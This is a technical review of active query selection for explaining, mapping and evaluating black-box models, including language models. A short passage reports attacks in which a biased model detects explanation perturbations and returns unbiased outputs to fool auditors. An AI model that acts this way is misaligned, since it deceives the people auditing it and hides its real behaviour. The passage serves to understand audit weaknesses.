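EAGLE came first on four of the six data sets. Tilia beat it on COMPAS, and GLIME beat it on ImageNet. EAGLE led BayesLIME by between 0.14 and 0.17 on German Credit, Adult and Magic, more than five standard errors in each case. On COMPAS it led BayesLIME by only 0.03, about one and a half standard errors.

Choosing queries actively did not generally improve stability. BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME on the tabular data and slightly more stable on images, while US-LIME and UnRAvEL were much less stable than LIME on all four tabular sets. Since BayesLIME and EAGLE use the same kind of surrogate, the gap between them is the best evidence in the table that the locality weight helps.

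Some of the other rows are harder to trust. Each MNIST image had 20 superpixels, and two lists of five picked from 20 at random would have an average similarity of about 0.15. UnRAvEL scored 0.148, so its explanations there were no more repeatable than random lists. Saini and Prasad had found the opposite in their own tests on three classification data sets, including Adult, where UnRAvEL's similarity was 0.70 to 0.85 and LIME's was 0.17 to 0.48. They used a different type of black box and only 100 queries per explanation, which may account for part of the difference. Prasad is an author of both papers, so an outdated or careless reading of the method is unlikely to be the cause.

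DLIME, another method in the comparison, makes its explanations deterministic by replacing random perturbations with clusters of real data. It should score 1 whenever the input and data stay the same, but it scored between 0.12 and 0.41. Either the runs differed in more than their random perturbations, or the implementation differed from the original method.

The ranking also depends on the details of EAGLE. An earlier abstract, *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, compared versions of EAGLE based on information gain and BALD. BALD did better on COMPAS, at 0.886, and on German Credit, while information gain did better on Adult and on a diabetes data set. The two scores are the same quantity for the same surrogate, so the difference must come from how the researchers approximated them or applied the locality weights.

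### Query savings over BayesLIME

Chugh and colleagues measured savings by counting how many queries EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME's result after 500 queries. They compared results using *D-efficiency* and a consistency score. D-efficiency, defined as (det V<sub>0</sub> / det V<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/d</sup>, measures how far the queries have shrunk the uncertainty about the coefficients. The consistency score falls when coefficients change sign or rank between runs.

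| Data set | Queries to match D-efficiency | Saving | Queries to match consistency | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 390 | 22% | 70 | 86% |
| German Credit | 340 | 32% | 180 | 64% |
| Adult | 310 | 38% | 240 | 52% |
| Magic | 310 | 38% | 110 | 78% |
| MNIST | 380 | 24% | 60 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 390 | 22% | 200 | 60% |

The savings of 22% to 38% on D-efficiency are weak evidence of better explanations, because EAGLE selects each query to increase the total information gain as much as possible, and the logarithm of D-efficiency is proportional to that total. BayesLIME ignores the locality weight in its selection, so it was almost bound to do worse on this measure. D-efficiency also doesn't depend on the black box's answers, so anyone could calculate it for the same perturbations without sending any queries.

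Consistency depends on the answers, so the savings of 52% to 88% are more informative, although EAGLE did not reach BayesLIME's level for every input. Both measures can also improve without new evidence. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior, pulling the coefficients harder towards zero, D-efficiency rose steadily on the tabular data, and consistency rose until the prior was about ten times its normal strength.

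### Stable explanations can be wrong

Using the same random perturbations in every run would make LIME's explanations identical, however badly the surrogate fitted the black box. EAGLE takes the highest-scoring candidates from a large pool, and its ranking doesn't depend on the black box's answers, so separate runs probably choose similar queries. This similarity alone may explain some of EAGLE's stability.

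More queries don't solve the problem if the surrogate has the wrong form. Suppose two features take the values −1 and 1, and the black box returns their product. If all four combinations are equally common, both linear coefficients are zero. After 400 queries their standard errors are about 0.05, and every run gives the explanation that neither feature matters, although together they determine the output completely. BayesLIME does warn of this, because it also reports how badly the surrogate fits, an error that would remain large.

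Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail where the black box is highly non-linear. *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (2025) addresses both the sampling and the linear form as possible causes of low fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that a surrogate must be simple enough to read but have enough capacity to follow the local boundary. Tilia's decision trees are one such compromise, and they also did well on stability.

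A model may be built to mislead this kind of probing. Saini and Prasad describe attacks in which a biased model detects LIME's perturbations, because they do not look like real data, and returns unbiased outputs for them. The resulting explanation could be misleading but stable across any number of runs. Slack and colleagues expect BayesLIME to be vulnerable too if it generates perturbations in the same way. A score that favours distant candidates could increase this vulnerability, since these are usually the easiest to detect.

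Chugh and colleagues did not measure fidelity, and no independent test of EAGLE appears to have been published. Slack and colleagues came closer to measuring fidelity in a study of 31 people. They hid the parts of handwritten digits that each explanation ranked as most important, then asked participants to name the digit. Participants were wrong 30.7% of the time when the hidden parts came from BayesLIME's explanations and 25.7% when they came from LIME's. This suggests that BayesLIME identified parts of the image that were slightly more informative to people, but the network may rely on different parts.

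An investigator can check fidelity directly by measuring the surrogate's weighted error on perturbations drawn at random from the neighbourhood and kept out of the fit. A check with 100 perturbations would use more than half of the 110 to 190 queries that EAGLE saved on D-efficiency.

### Attributing a language model's output to its context

The same approach can show which parts of a prompt a language model relied on. Suppose a model answers a question using 30 sentences retrieved from documents. Each sentence is a feature that is either present or absent, and each query removes, or *ablates*, some sentences. The query returns the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of its original reply. If removing a sentence makes the original reply much less probable, the reply probably depended on that sentence.

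In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose the ablations with *Thompson sampling*, which balances exploration against using what has already been learned. Their algorithm, CAMAB, fits a Bayesian linear surrogate with one coefficient per sentence. In each round it draws coefficients at random from their current distribution, keeps the sentences whose coefficients are positive and removes the rest. It then queries the language model and updates the distribution. Unlike EAGLE, CAMAB uses the model's earlier answers to choose ablations even though its surrogate is linear, because the draws centre on the current estimates.

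Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with two methods that ablate sentences at random, SHAP and ContextCite. ContextCite fits a linear surrogate with few non-zero coefficients. They used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They removed the top few sentences ranked by each method and measured how much the reply changed. The table shows how similar the new reply was to the original after they removed the top three sentences, so lower scores are better.

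| Method | Questions (HotpotQA): 20, 40 and 60 queries | News summaries: 20, 40 and 60 queries |
|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.464, 0.421, 0.418 | 0.526, 0.485, 0.480 |
| SHAP | 0.598, 0.471, 0.444 | 0.532, 0.483, 0.478 |
| ContextCite | 0.549, 0.537, 0.529 | 0.544, 0.535, 0.532 |

CAMAB with 40 queries did better than SHAP with 60 on the questions, but the two were nearly level on the summaries. Pan and colleagues suggest that news articles put their key information in predictable places, so every method finds it quickly. They report needing up to 30% fewer queries overall.

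Removing the top sentences gives better evidence than a stability score because it tests the language model itself. Pan and colleagues also compared the rankings with human labels for 200 questions. People had marked CAMAB's top sentence as supporting the answer in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP's. Human labels are a less direct test, since the model may have reached its answer from other sentences.

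Thompson sampling can identify influential sentences without measuring their influence accurately. Once a sentence's coefficient is two standard deviations above zero, CAMAB leaves that sentence out of only about 2% of later queries, which is less than one query in a budget of 40. By then the results show that the sentence matters, but estimating how much it matters requires more queries without it. CAMAB therefore suits an investigator who wants to find the few most important sentences. For accurate coefficients across the whole context, a rule that reduces uncertainty about all of them would be better. Pan and colleagues expect SHAP and ContextCite to give more plausible attributions when the budget is large.

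Redundant sentences are a problem for any additive surrogate. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one changes almost nothing, and both may look unimportant until a query removes them together. Pan and colleagues argue that their surrogate's covariance matrix reveals such pairs, and give an example in which sentences on the same sub-topic cluster together. But the matrix records only which sentences appeared together in the queries. The language model's answers affect it only through the choice of later queries, so an investigator should confirm a suspected pair by removing both sentences.

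*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate of the language model and a separate interpreter that scores the sentences of the prompt. It compares these scores with the importance ratings that language models give each sentence when asked directly. CAMAB needs no such training, but it needs word probabilities, which some providers do not return. An investigator who sees only the generated text could instead compare each new reply with the original, though at a non-zero temperature the two would differ even if no sentence had been removed.

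## How many queries does it take to map a model's behaviour everywhere?

A surrogate that maps the whole model has to be accurate across a reference distribution, whereas one that explains a single decision only has to be accurate near one input. The map's error, ε, is the share of that distribution on which the surrogate and the black box give different answers. How quickly ε falls as queries are added depends on the shape of the black box's decision boundary and on whether the surrogate can represent it.

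### Boundaries the surrogate can match exactly

The number of queries needed to find the loan threshold grows with log(1/ε) when they are chosen and with 1/ε when they are random. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a method that extends this saving to boundaries in many dimensions. The learner keeps every surrogate that fits all the answers so far and considers candidate inputs one at a time. If the surrogates all predict the same answer for a candidate, the learner skips it. Otherwise, it sends the query and discards the surrogates that were wrong.

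When one of the surrogates matches the black box perfectly, this takes at most about

θ · *d* · log(1/ε)

queries, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here *d* measures how flexible the surrogates are, which for a linear boundary is roughly the number of features. Random queries need about *d*/ε. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many random queries but only one and a half times as many chosen ones.

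The factor θ is the *disagreement coefficient*. It is defined using the surrogates that differ from the best one on at most a fraction *r* of inputs. θ is the largest ratio, over all values of *r*, between the share of inputs on which at least one of these surrogates differs from the best one and *r* itself. A threshold can move by *r* in either direction, which puts 2*r* of the inputs in dispute, so θ is 2. For linear boundaries, θ is usually moderate. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary passes through its centre, θ is at most the square root of the number of features.

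θ can also be very large. Suppose the credit model refuses a single band of incomes, from 70,000 to 72,000, and approves all others. If incomes are spread evenly up to 100,000, the band holds 2% of applicants and θ is at least 50. Until a query lands in the band, it could be anywhere, so every income is in dispute. Random search takes 50 queries on average to hit it. After that, bisection needs only about five queries at each edge to locate it to within 100. Nearly all the cost goes into finding the band, and choosing queries hardly reduces that part.

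### Surrogates that are too simple

Let ν be the lowest error that any surrogate of the chosen kind can reach. If the surrogates are too simple to match the black box, ν is above zero even when the answers contain no noise. To come within ε of this lowest error, the improved method that Dasgupta describes takes about

θ · (*d* log<sup>2</sup>(1/ε) + *d*ν<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>)

queries, while random sampling takes about *d*/ε + *d*ν/ε<sup>2</sup>. When ε is much smaller than ν, the last term in each formula dominates, and the saving is about a factor of 1/ν, leaving θ aside. If the best small tree disagrees with the black box on 5% of inputs, that is a factor of 20. At 20% disagreement, it is a factor of 5. In the worst case no active learner can avoid the term ν<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, however clever its rule.

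Mussmann and Liang (2018) found the same pattern in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*. Across 21 data sets with logistic regression, uncertainty sampling saved the most labels where the final classifier had the lowest error. An investigator who uses a very simple surrogate therefore gets a less faithful map and saves less by choosing the queries.

Random answers also reduce the saving, especially near the boundary, where the learner's region of disagreement gets noisier as it shrinks. This noise is likely with a language model at a non-zero temperature, since the prompts it refuses only some of the time are the ones at the boundary between refusing and answering.

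### Smooth scores and sharp edges

Many black boxes return a score instead of a decision. *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (Castro, Willett and Nowak, 2005) showed that for these models, the benefit of choosing which inputs to query depends on whether the difficult parts of the function are spread out or concentrated in one place.

Suppose the score is a smooth function of *d* features and is about equally complicated everywhere. With *n* noisy answers, the worst-case squared error of the best possible method falls in proportion to

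*n*<sup>−2α/(2α+*d*)</sup>

where α measures smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function. Castro and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing queries improves this exponent. With α = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as many queries for 10 features and 64 times as many for 20, whether or not the investigator uses the answers to choose them. The exponent applies only to noisy answers, but the reason behind it is more general. If no region is harder than the others, an even spread of queries is already a good design.

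Some theoretical results are more encouraging. *Optimal Sampling Density for Nonparametric Regression* (2021) discusses Bull's method, which is provably faster for all but a negligible set of smooth functions. In the paper's experiment, however, the predicted gain did not appear at moderate sample sizes, which are the sizes people use active learning for.

Sabato and Munos (2014) note in *Active Regression by Stratification* that, whether or not the learner chooses its inputs, the number of queries for linear regression generally has to grow as 1/ε, where ε is now the excess squared error. Choosing inputs can still lower the constant factor, which is a more modest saving, like BayesLIME's.

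If a credit model returns only decisions, its output changes only at the decision boundary, and choosing the queries actively improves the exponent in the rate at which the error falls. With the best passive method, the error falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. Castro and colleagues' active method can get arbitrarily close to *n*<sup>−1/(*d*−1)</sup>, the limit for any active method. The table shows what these rates imply for an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

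| Features | Passive queries | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Choosing the queries cuts the number needed by a factor of 100 in every row, but each extra feature still multiplies that number by 100. Linear boundaries avoid this growth only because the surrogate is restricted to linear boundaries. With twenty features and a boundary of arbitrary shape, a complete map takes too many queries to be practical, however the queries are chosen.

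The method of Castro and colleagues starts with a preview, which spreads half the queries evenly over the input space and fits a coarse tree that divides the space into boxes. The tree keeps its smallest boxes where the answers change. These boxes mark the approximate boundary, so the method places the other half of the queries there. The preview can easily miss a piece of the boundary that lines up with the edges of the boxes, which would spoil the final estimate, so the method repeats the preview fit with the boxes shifted along each feature in turn. With two features, this two-step version improves the exponent from 1/2 to 2/3, and further rounds bring it close to 1.

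A simpler approach works if the decision changes only once along some feature. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes how to turn the problem into many threshold searches. In the credit model, the investigator could divide debt and years of employment into ten brackets each and bisect on income within each of the 100 combinations. At ten queries per search, the whole map takes 1,000 queries. The investigator then assumes that the threshold stays about the same within each combination, which is reasonable if the boundary is smooth.

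### The hidden group

Many active learners fit one surrogate and query the candidate closest to the surrogate's decision boundary. This can fail in a way that no number of further queries will correct. In Dasgupta's example, the inputs lie in four groups along a line. For the credit model, the groups could be as follows, from lowest incomes to highest.

| Group | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|
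| 1 | 45% | refuse |
| 2 | 5% | approve |
| 3 | 5% | refuse the lower half, approve the upper half |
| 4 | 45% | approve |

The surrogate is a single threshold. If the investigator starts with ten random queries, there is a 35% chance that all ten fall in groups 1 and 4. The first fitted threshold then lies between those groups, somewhere in group 3. The next queries go there too and gradually locate the point in the middle of group 3 where the decision changes. Every answer fits the surrogate, so the learner never queries group 2. It settles on a threshold that misclassifies all of group 2, an error of 5%. A threshold just below group 2 would misclassify only the lower half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

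Density weighting does not solve this, because groups 2 and 3 are equally common and the surrogate confidently predicts refusal throughout group 2. Choosing some queries at random would reveal the approvals there, but that may not be enough. If the investigator has collected 50 refusals in the lower half of group 3 and three approvals in group 2, the wrong threshold still fits the most answers. The queries no longer represent the applicants, so the fit has to correct for how the investigator chose them.

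Langford's *Active Learning* uses the same example, adds that the problem occurs in practice, and gives a correction. The learner queries each candidate with some probability *p* and counts the answer 1/*p* times in the fit. An approval in group 2 that had a one in ten chance of being queried counts as ten approvals. As long as *p* is never zero, the learner eventually finds the best threshold. To save queries, Langford's rule lowers *p* when every surrogate that would give the opposite answer fits the data much worse.

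Another solution is to keep all the plausible surrogates instead of only the best one. After seed queries in groups 1 and 4, any threshold between those groups fits the answers, so the surrogates still disagree about all of group 2 and the learner queries it. Dasgupta also describes a method that first sorts the inputs into nested clusters. The learner can choose which cluster to query but must draw the input from it at random. It makes more queries in clusters with mixed answers and splits them into smaller clusters, but makes few in nearly uniform ones. This works well if the model makes the same decision throughout most clusters, and the random draws keep the error estimates valid even if it doesn't.

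### Trees that describe the whole model

TREPAN, the algorithm that imitates a neural network with a decision tree, has to decide which part of the tree to extend next. Craven and Shavlik give each node the score

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured on those inputs. A node with 20% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.02, so it comes before a node with 2% of the inputs and 50% fidelity, which scores 0.01. This is density weighting applied to regions instead of single inputs, with measured disagreement in place of the surrogate's own uncertainty.

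Within a node, TREPAN generates random queries by drawing each feature independently from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node. The inputs therefore include combinations that never occur in practice, as also happens when an auditor redraws one feature. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN only with tree learners that use no queries, and TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four data sets. This shows that having the network label extra inputs helps, but not whether using the node score to place queries worked better than spreading the same queries at random.

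In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs, which preserves some of the relationships between features. For each leaf of the tree, their method draws new inputs from the part of this distribution that satisfies the leaf's conditions and labels them with the black box. It then splits the leaf where doing so most reduces how mixed the labels are, weighted by the leaf's share of the distribution.

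Their most informative baseline is the "born-again" tree, an older method that they ran with the same fitted distribution. It draws inputs from the whole distribution and keeps those that reach the leaf. The discarded inputs use no queries, but so few draws reach a leaf deep in the tree that the method obtains few new inputs there. Bastani and colleagues' trees were more faithful at every size they tried, both for a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and for a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

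Bastani and colleagues' trees also varied less between runs than those from the born-again method. With 2,000 inputs per leaf, 52% of the corresponding nodes in two extracted trees were identical, compared with 22% for the born-again method. With 20,000 inputs, the figures were 67% and 25%. Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough queries their tree converges on the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data, but that tree can still differ from the black box.

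They also compared their method with CART, a standard tree learner that makes no extra queries, on twelve more models, and theirs was more faithful every time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the improvement ranged from 0.967 to 0.970 for a model of skin diseases up to 0.818 to 0.900 for a model of prostate cancer.

Neither tree method uses uncertainty to pick individual inputs, and there is some evidence against relying on it entirely when the surrogate is small. In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) trained small models on examples chosen by how uncertain a stronger model was about them. In one example with a depth-five tree, a well-chosen mix raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.63 to 0.77. Using only the most uncertain examples was often not best, so their method learns the mix by trial. They already had every label and measured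 accuracy on the true labels, so the experiment shows which examples suit a small tree but not how many queries an investigator would save.

*AID* (2021) selects individual inputs on which it predicts that the surrogate and the black box will disagree. In its setting, a hospital wants to learn how a vendor's disease model works while sending the vendor as few patient records as possible. After each round, the method marks the past queries on which the two models clearly differ, trains a classifier to recognise such records, and queries new records that the classifier selects. *AID* reports average improvements of up to 13.8% over the best competing method. The classifier can only learn from disagreements that earlier queries have found, so the method could also miss a group like group 2.

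### Software tests

The clearest comparison with random queries comes from software testing. For each of eight functions, Walkinshaw and Fraser used their committee to pick five of 1,000 random inputs in each of 60 rounds. They compared this with running random inputs and with running inputs as different as possible from earlier ones.

For each of the eight functions, the committee detected the most planted faults on average, and its lead over both baselines was statistically significant for four. Some of the significant differences were small, such as 447.5 faults against 442.8 for random inputs. For a function that converts a period of time to weeks, the averages were 305 and 250, but one exceptional run accounted for much of the gap. These counts measure how well the inputs expose faults. Walkinshaw and Fraser did not study how this relates to the surrogates' accuracy, so the experiment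 does not show that the committee produced a better map.

### Preferences and boundaries in language models

A language model's choices between pairs of outcomes can also serve as material for a map. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The surrogate assigns each outcome *x* a utility with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>, and predicts that the model picks *x* over *y* with probability

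Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, a gap of 2 between the means gives a probability of 92%, and a gap of 0.2 gives 56%.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and each needs several queries because Mazeika and colleagues also reversed the order of the two options. They therefore chose pairs adaptively, focusing on those likely to be most informative, and report higher accuracy than with the same number of queries on random pairs.

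If a model's choices were perfectly consistent, a standard sorting algorithm could rank all 500 outcomes with fewer than 4,000 comparisons. Random pairs would require far more, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two outcomes that are adjacent in the ranking. Real choices are less consistent, but in the largest models Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Near ties are the main obstacle, since a rule that chooses queries by entropy would keep selecting them.

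*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) queried all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with repetitions, rather than actively selecting pairs. Sorting 144 consistently ranked items takes fewer than 900 comparisons, but querying every pair allows a direct test of whether a consistent ranking exists. An investigator who assumes a consistent ranking when choosing pairs should also query some random pairs or triples to check that assumption.

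In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models a prompt containing labelled points with two numerical features and asked them to classify a new point. Each map took 2,500 queries, one for every point on a 50 by 50 grid, with no active selection. The maps for models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and for GPT-4o showed ragged boundaries and scattered islands of one class inside the other, even when a straight line separated the two classes.

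Bisecting along each of the 50 rows would have taken about 300 queries instead of 2,500. But bisection assumes that the answer changes only once per row, so it would have produced a neat boundary and missed most of the islands, which were the main finding. The maps also changed when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the examples in the prompt or renamed the labels, so each map describes the model's behaviour with one particular prompt. They used active learning for a different purpose, to make the boundaries smoother.

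### When random queries do better

Uncertainty sampling can do worse than random selection even without noise or hidden groups. In *Margin-based Sampling in High Dimensions* (2023), Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang proved this for logistic regression with many features. The result holds even if the learner knows the true boundary and selects the inputs closest to it. They also found supporting evidence on 20 data sets from fields such as finance and chemistry.

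A simpler learner shows how this can happen. Suppose the answer depends only on whether the first of 1,000 normally distributed features is positive. The learner reverses the sign of every input with a negative answer, then averages all the inputs to estimate the direction that separates the classes. After 1,000 random queries, it gets about 29% of new inputs wrong. If the first feature of every query is instead between −0.1 and 0.1, it gets 48% wrong, hardly better than a coin toss. The first feature is so small in these inputs that chance variation in the other 999 outweighs it in the average. Someone who represents prompts by thousands of numerical features and can make only a few hundred queries may face the same problem.

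Budget size matters in low dimensions too. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that the best queries are typical inputs when the budget is small and atypical ones when it is large. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, a method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labelled images chosen for typicality, far higher than with ten random ones.

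There is no general rule for when a budget stops being small. In a simulation by Dasgupta with ten features and a lowest possible error of 5%, choosing queries gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. After that it helped a great deal, and 50 chosen queries achieved what took about 500 random ones. In Frey's tests on tabular data, the change came at roughly 40 labels. Investigators can seldom try several strategies and keep the best, because Li and colleagues consider such comparisons too time-consuming to be realistic, and each strategy tested on a black box also uses up queries. They can instead start with typical or evenly spread queries and use the surrogate to predict the answers to each new batch before running it. Once the surrogate predicts most of them correctly, its boundary is probably good enough to guide the search.

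## Can chosen queries measure an average or a gap between groups?

Queries chosen for their uncertainty over-represent hard cases, so an auditor who simply averages the answers can get a result far from the true average.

Suppose an expert can judge whether the credit model decided an application correctly, and the auditor can request 200 judgements from a pool of 10,000 applications. The model gets 30% of the 1,000 borderline applications wrong and 2% of the 9,000 clear-cut ones, so its true error rate is 4.8%. If the auditor picks 160 borderline applications and 40 clear-cut ones, the expected number of errors is 48.8, or 24.4% of the sample. Requesting more judgements in the same proportions doesn't correct this overestimate.

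Weighting removes this bias. Borderline applications make up 80% of the sample but 10% of the pool, so each counts as an eighth of an application. Clear-cut ones make up 20% of the sample but 90% of the pool, so each counts 4.5 times. The weighted total is 48/8 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 9.6 errors in 200, or 4.8%.

| Division of the 200 queries | Borderline | Clear-cut | Unweighted estimate | Standard error after weighting |
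|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | about 180 | 4.8% | 1.5 points |
| Mostly borderline | 160 | 40 | 24.4% | 2.0 points |
| In proportion to expected errors | 125 | 75 | 19.5% | 1.5 points |
| Lowest standard error | 53 | 147 | 9.4% | 1.2 points |

The weighted estimate is right on average in every row, but the mostly borderline sample is less precise than a random one. Its 40 clear-cut queries represent 9,000 applications, so one error among them moves the estimate by more than two points. The last row uses *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a number of queries proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its answers. Random sampling would need about 310 queries to be as precise, so Neyman allocation uses about a third fewer queries in this example. The auditor needs a rough idea of the error rates in advance to set the allocation, which a surrogate can supply.

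### Weighting by selection probability

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a pool in which the investigator queries each input at most once. Let *N* be the size of the pool, *M* the budget, and *q*<sub>m</sub> the probability with which the investigator selected query number *m* from the inputs that remained. Its weight is

*v*<sub>m</sub> = 1 + [(*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)] · [1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1) *q*<sub>m</sub>) − 1]

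The estimate is the average of weight times *loss*, where the loss is either 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or a graded penalty. If every remaining input is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights are 1. If the budget is small compared with the pool, an input that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection gets a weight of about a tenth. The simpler weight 1/(*Nq*<sub>m</sub>) would leave some bias, because the investigator cannot draw the same input twice.

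Every remaining input must have some chance of selection, a condition Langford also places on weighted fitting. The basic query loop violates this condition because it always takes the highest-scoring candidate. If a rule never selects clear-cut applications, the weighted estimate leaves out their errors and averages 3.0% instead of 4.8%.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a query at random with a small probability and following the score the rest of the time. The resulting estimate is unbiased but can be very imprecise. If one query in ten is random, each random query gets a weight of about ten and the others get almost no weight, so the variance is roughly ten times that of random sampling. A selection probability that rises gradually with the score avoids this.

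The correction matters more for measurement than for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it improved linear regression but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks, where the bias it removes can reduce overfitting. Bias has no such benefit when estimating an error rate.

### Choosing queries in active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, combined these weights with a rule for choosing the queries. They assume that running the model is cheap and that correct answers are expensive, so the oracle is whoever supplies the correct answer. The surrogate also has a different job here. It predicts the correct answer, and comparing this with the model's output gives an expected loss for each input. If the model gives answer *y* the probability *f*(*y*) and the surrogate gives it π(*y*), the expected logarithmic loss is

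−Σ<sub>y</sub> π(*y*) log *f*(*y*)

Kossen and colleagues select inputs with probability proportional to the expected loss. If the surrogate predicted every loss perfectly, one weighted query would give the exact average. But in the credit example, errors within each group occur by chance, so the rule produces the 125 to 75 division in the table, which is no more precise than random sampling. The rule helps more when losses vary widely and the surrogate can predict where they are high.

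In tests on image classifiers, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler data sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Using the tested model's own uncertainty instead of a separate surrogate was less reliable, and it did worse than random sampling for a network trained on 250 pictures of clothing. A model's uncertainty is low for its confident mistakes, which contribute most to the loss. A random forest was no better at the task than this network, but it was the best surrogate because it made different mistakes.

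BALD, which scores inputs by information gain, did worse than plain entropy. BALD doesn't count uncertainty that comes from noise, but inputs with noisy answers can cause a large part of the average loss.

### Letting a surrogate fill in the rest

Another way to remove the bias is to use the queries only to train the surrogate, then average the loss it predicts over the entire pool. The queried inputs can then be unusual without biasing the estimate, provided that the surrogate is accurate on the others. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) chooses queries for this purpose with a version of BALD that multiplies each disagreement by the loss it would affect. An input scores highly if the surrogate is uncertain about it and the answer could change the estimate.

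They tested this on a network that had learned handwritten digits from a training set without any 7s, and measured its loss on a pool that included them. Their score selected many 7s at first, then other digits once it was clear how badly the network did on 7s. Selection by expected loss kept choosing almost only 7s, so the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. Filling in was more accurate than both weighting and random sampling. It also allows the investigator to select the top candidate every time. The surrogate's predictions for the whole pool improve as it does, whereas a weight stays fixed even if the investigator later learns that the early selection probabilities were poor.

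Filling in depends on an accurate surrogate. Suppose the surrogate correctly estimates a 30% error rate on borderline applications but estimates 4% on clear-cut ones, where the true rate is 2%. The overall estimate is then 6.6%, and enlarging the pool will not correct it. When Kossen and colleagues broke down the error in the digit experiment, the finite pool and the limits of the surrogate's form together accounted for less than 0.04% of it. Almost all the rest came from imperfect training.

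In another test, the surrogates had learned from 40,000 labelled photographs, and filling in used none of the new labels but still gave better estimates than weighting. In the digit experiment, both methods did poorly unless the surrogate learned from the new labels.

The two corrections can be combined. The auditor averages the surrogate's predictions over the pool, then adds the weighted average of the differences between observed and predicted losses. In the credit example, the queries would show that the surrogate overstates the error rate on clear-cut applications by two points. These applications make up 90% of the pool, so the correction is −1.8 points and the estimate returns to 4.8%. The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, though a better surrogate makes it more precise.

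Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, build on a method of this kind to measure the accuracy of language models. They use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right. They needed up to five times fewer queries than uniform sampling to get equally narrow confidence intervals.

Weighting the existing labels cannot correct for parts of the population that have no labels. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, give the example of a diagnostic system whose test data include only patients whom doctors had already decided to screen. Their method simulates the labels that a new batch might receive and chooses the batch that should leave the least uncertainty about average performance. On real and simulated data with severe selection bias, it did better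 than common active learning rules.

### Active testing on language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed for active testing enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate is another language model with up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt, and they never update it. They tested the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 4B on text classification. Only some of the tested models had examples in their prompts.

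Across four of the tasks, the squared error of the estimated loss was 32% lower than with random selection. Because this error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, random selection would need about 1.5 times as many labels to achieve the same reduction. Reductions were usually 25% to 50%, and the best were around 80%, which would take about five times as many random labels.

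The gain was smaller for the most capable model. The table shows the squared error of active testing divided by that of random selection after 400 labels, with the 7-billion-parameter model as the surrogate. Values below 1 mean active testing had the lower error.

| Task | 7B model without examples | 70B model with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.36 | 0.94 |
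| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Hate speech | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.83 | 1.30 |

A weak surrogate seems unable to predict where a much better model will go wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter model on subjective and objective sentences, the correlation between the surrogate's score and the actual loss was close to zero. This seriously limits anyone testing a leading model, because there may be no better model to use as a surrogate.

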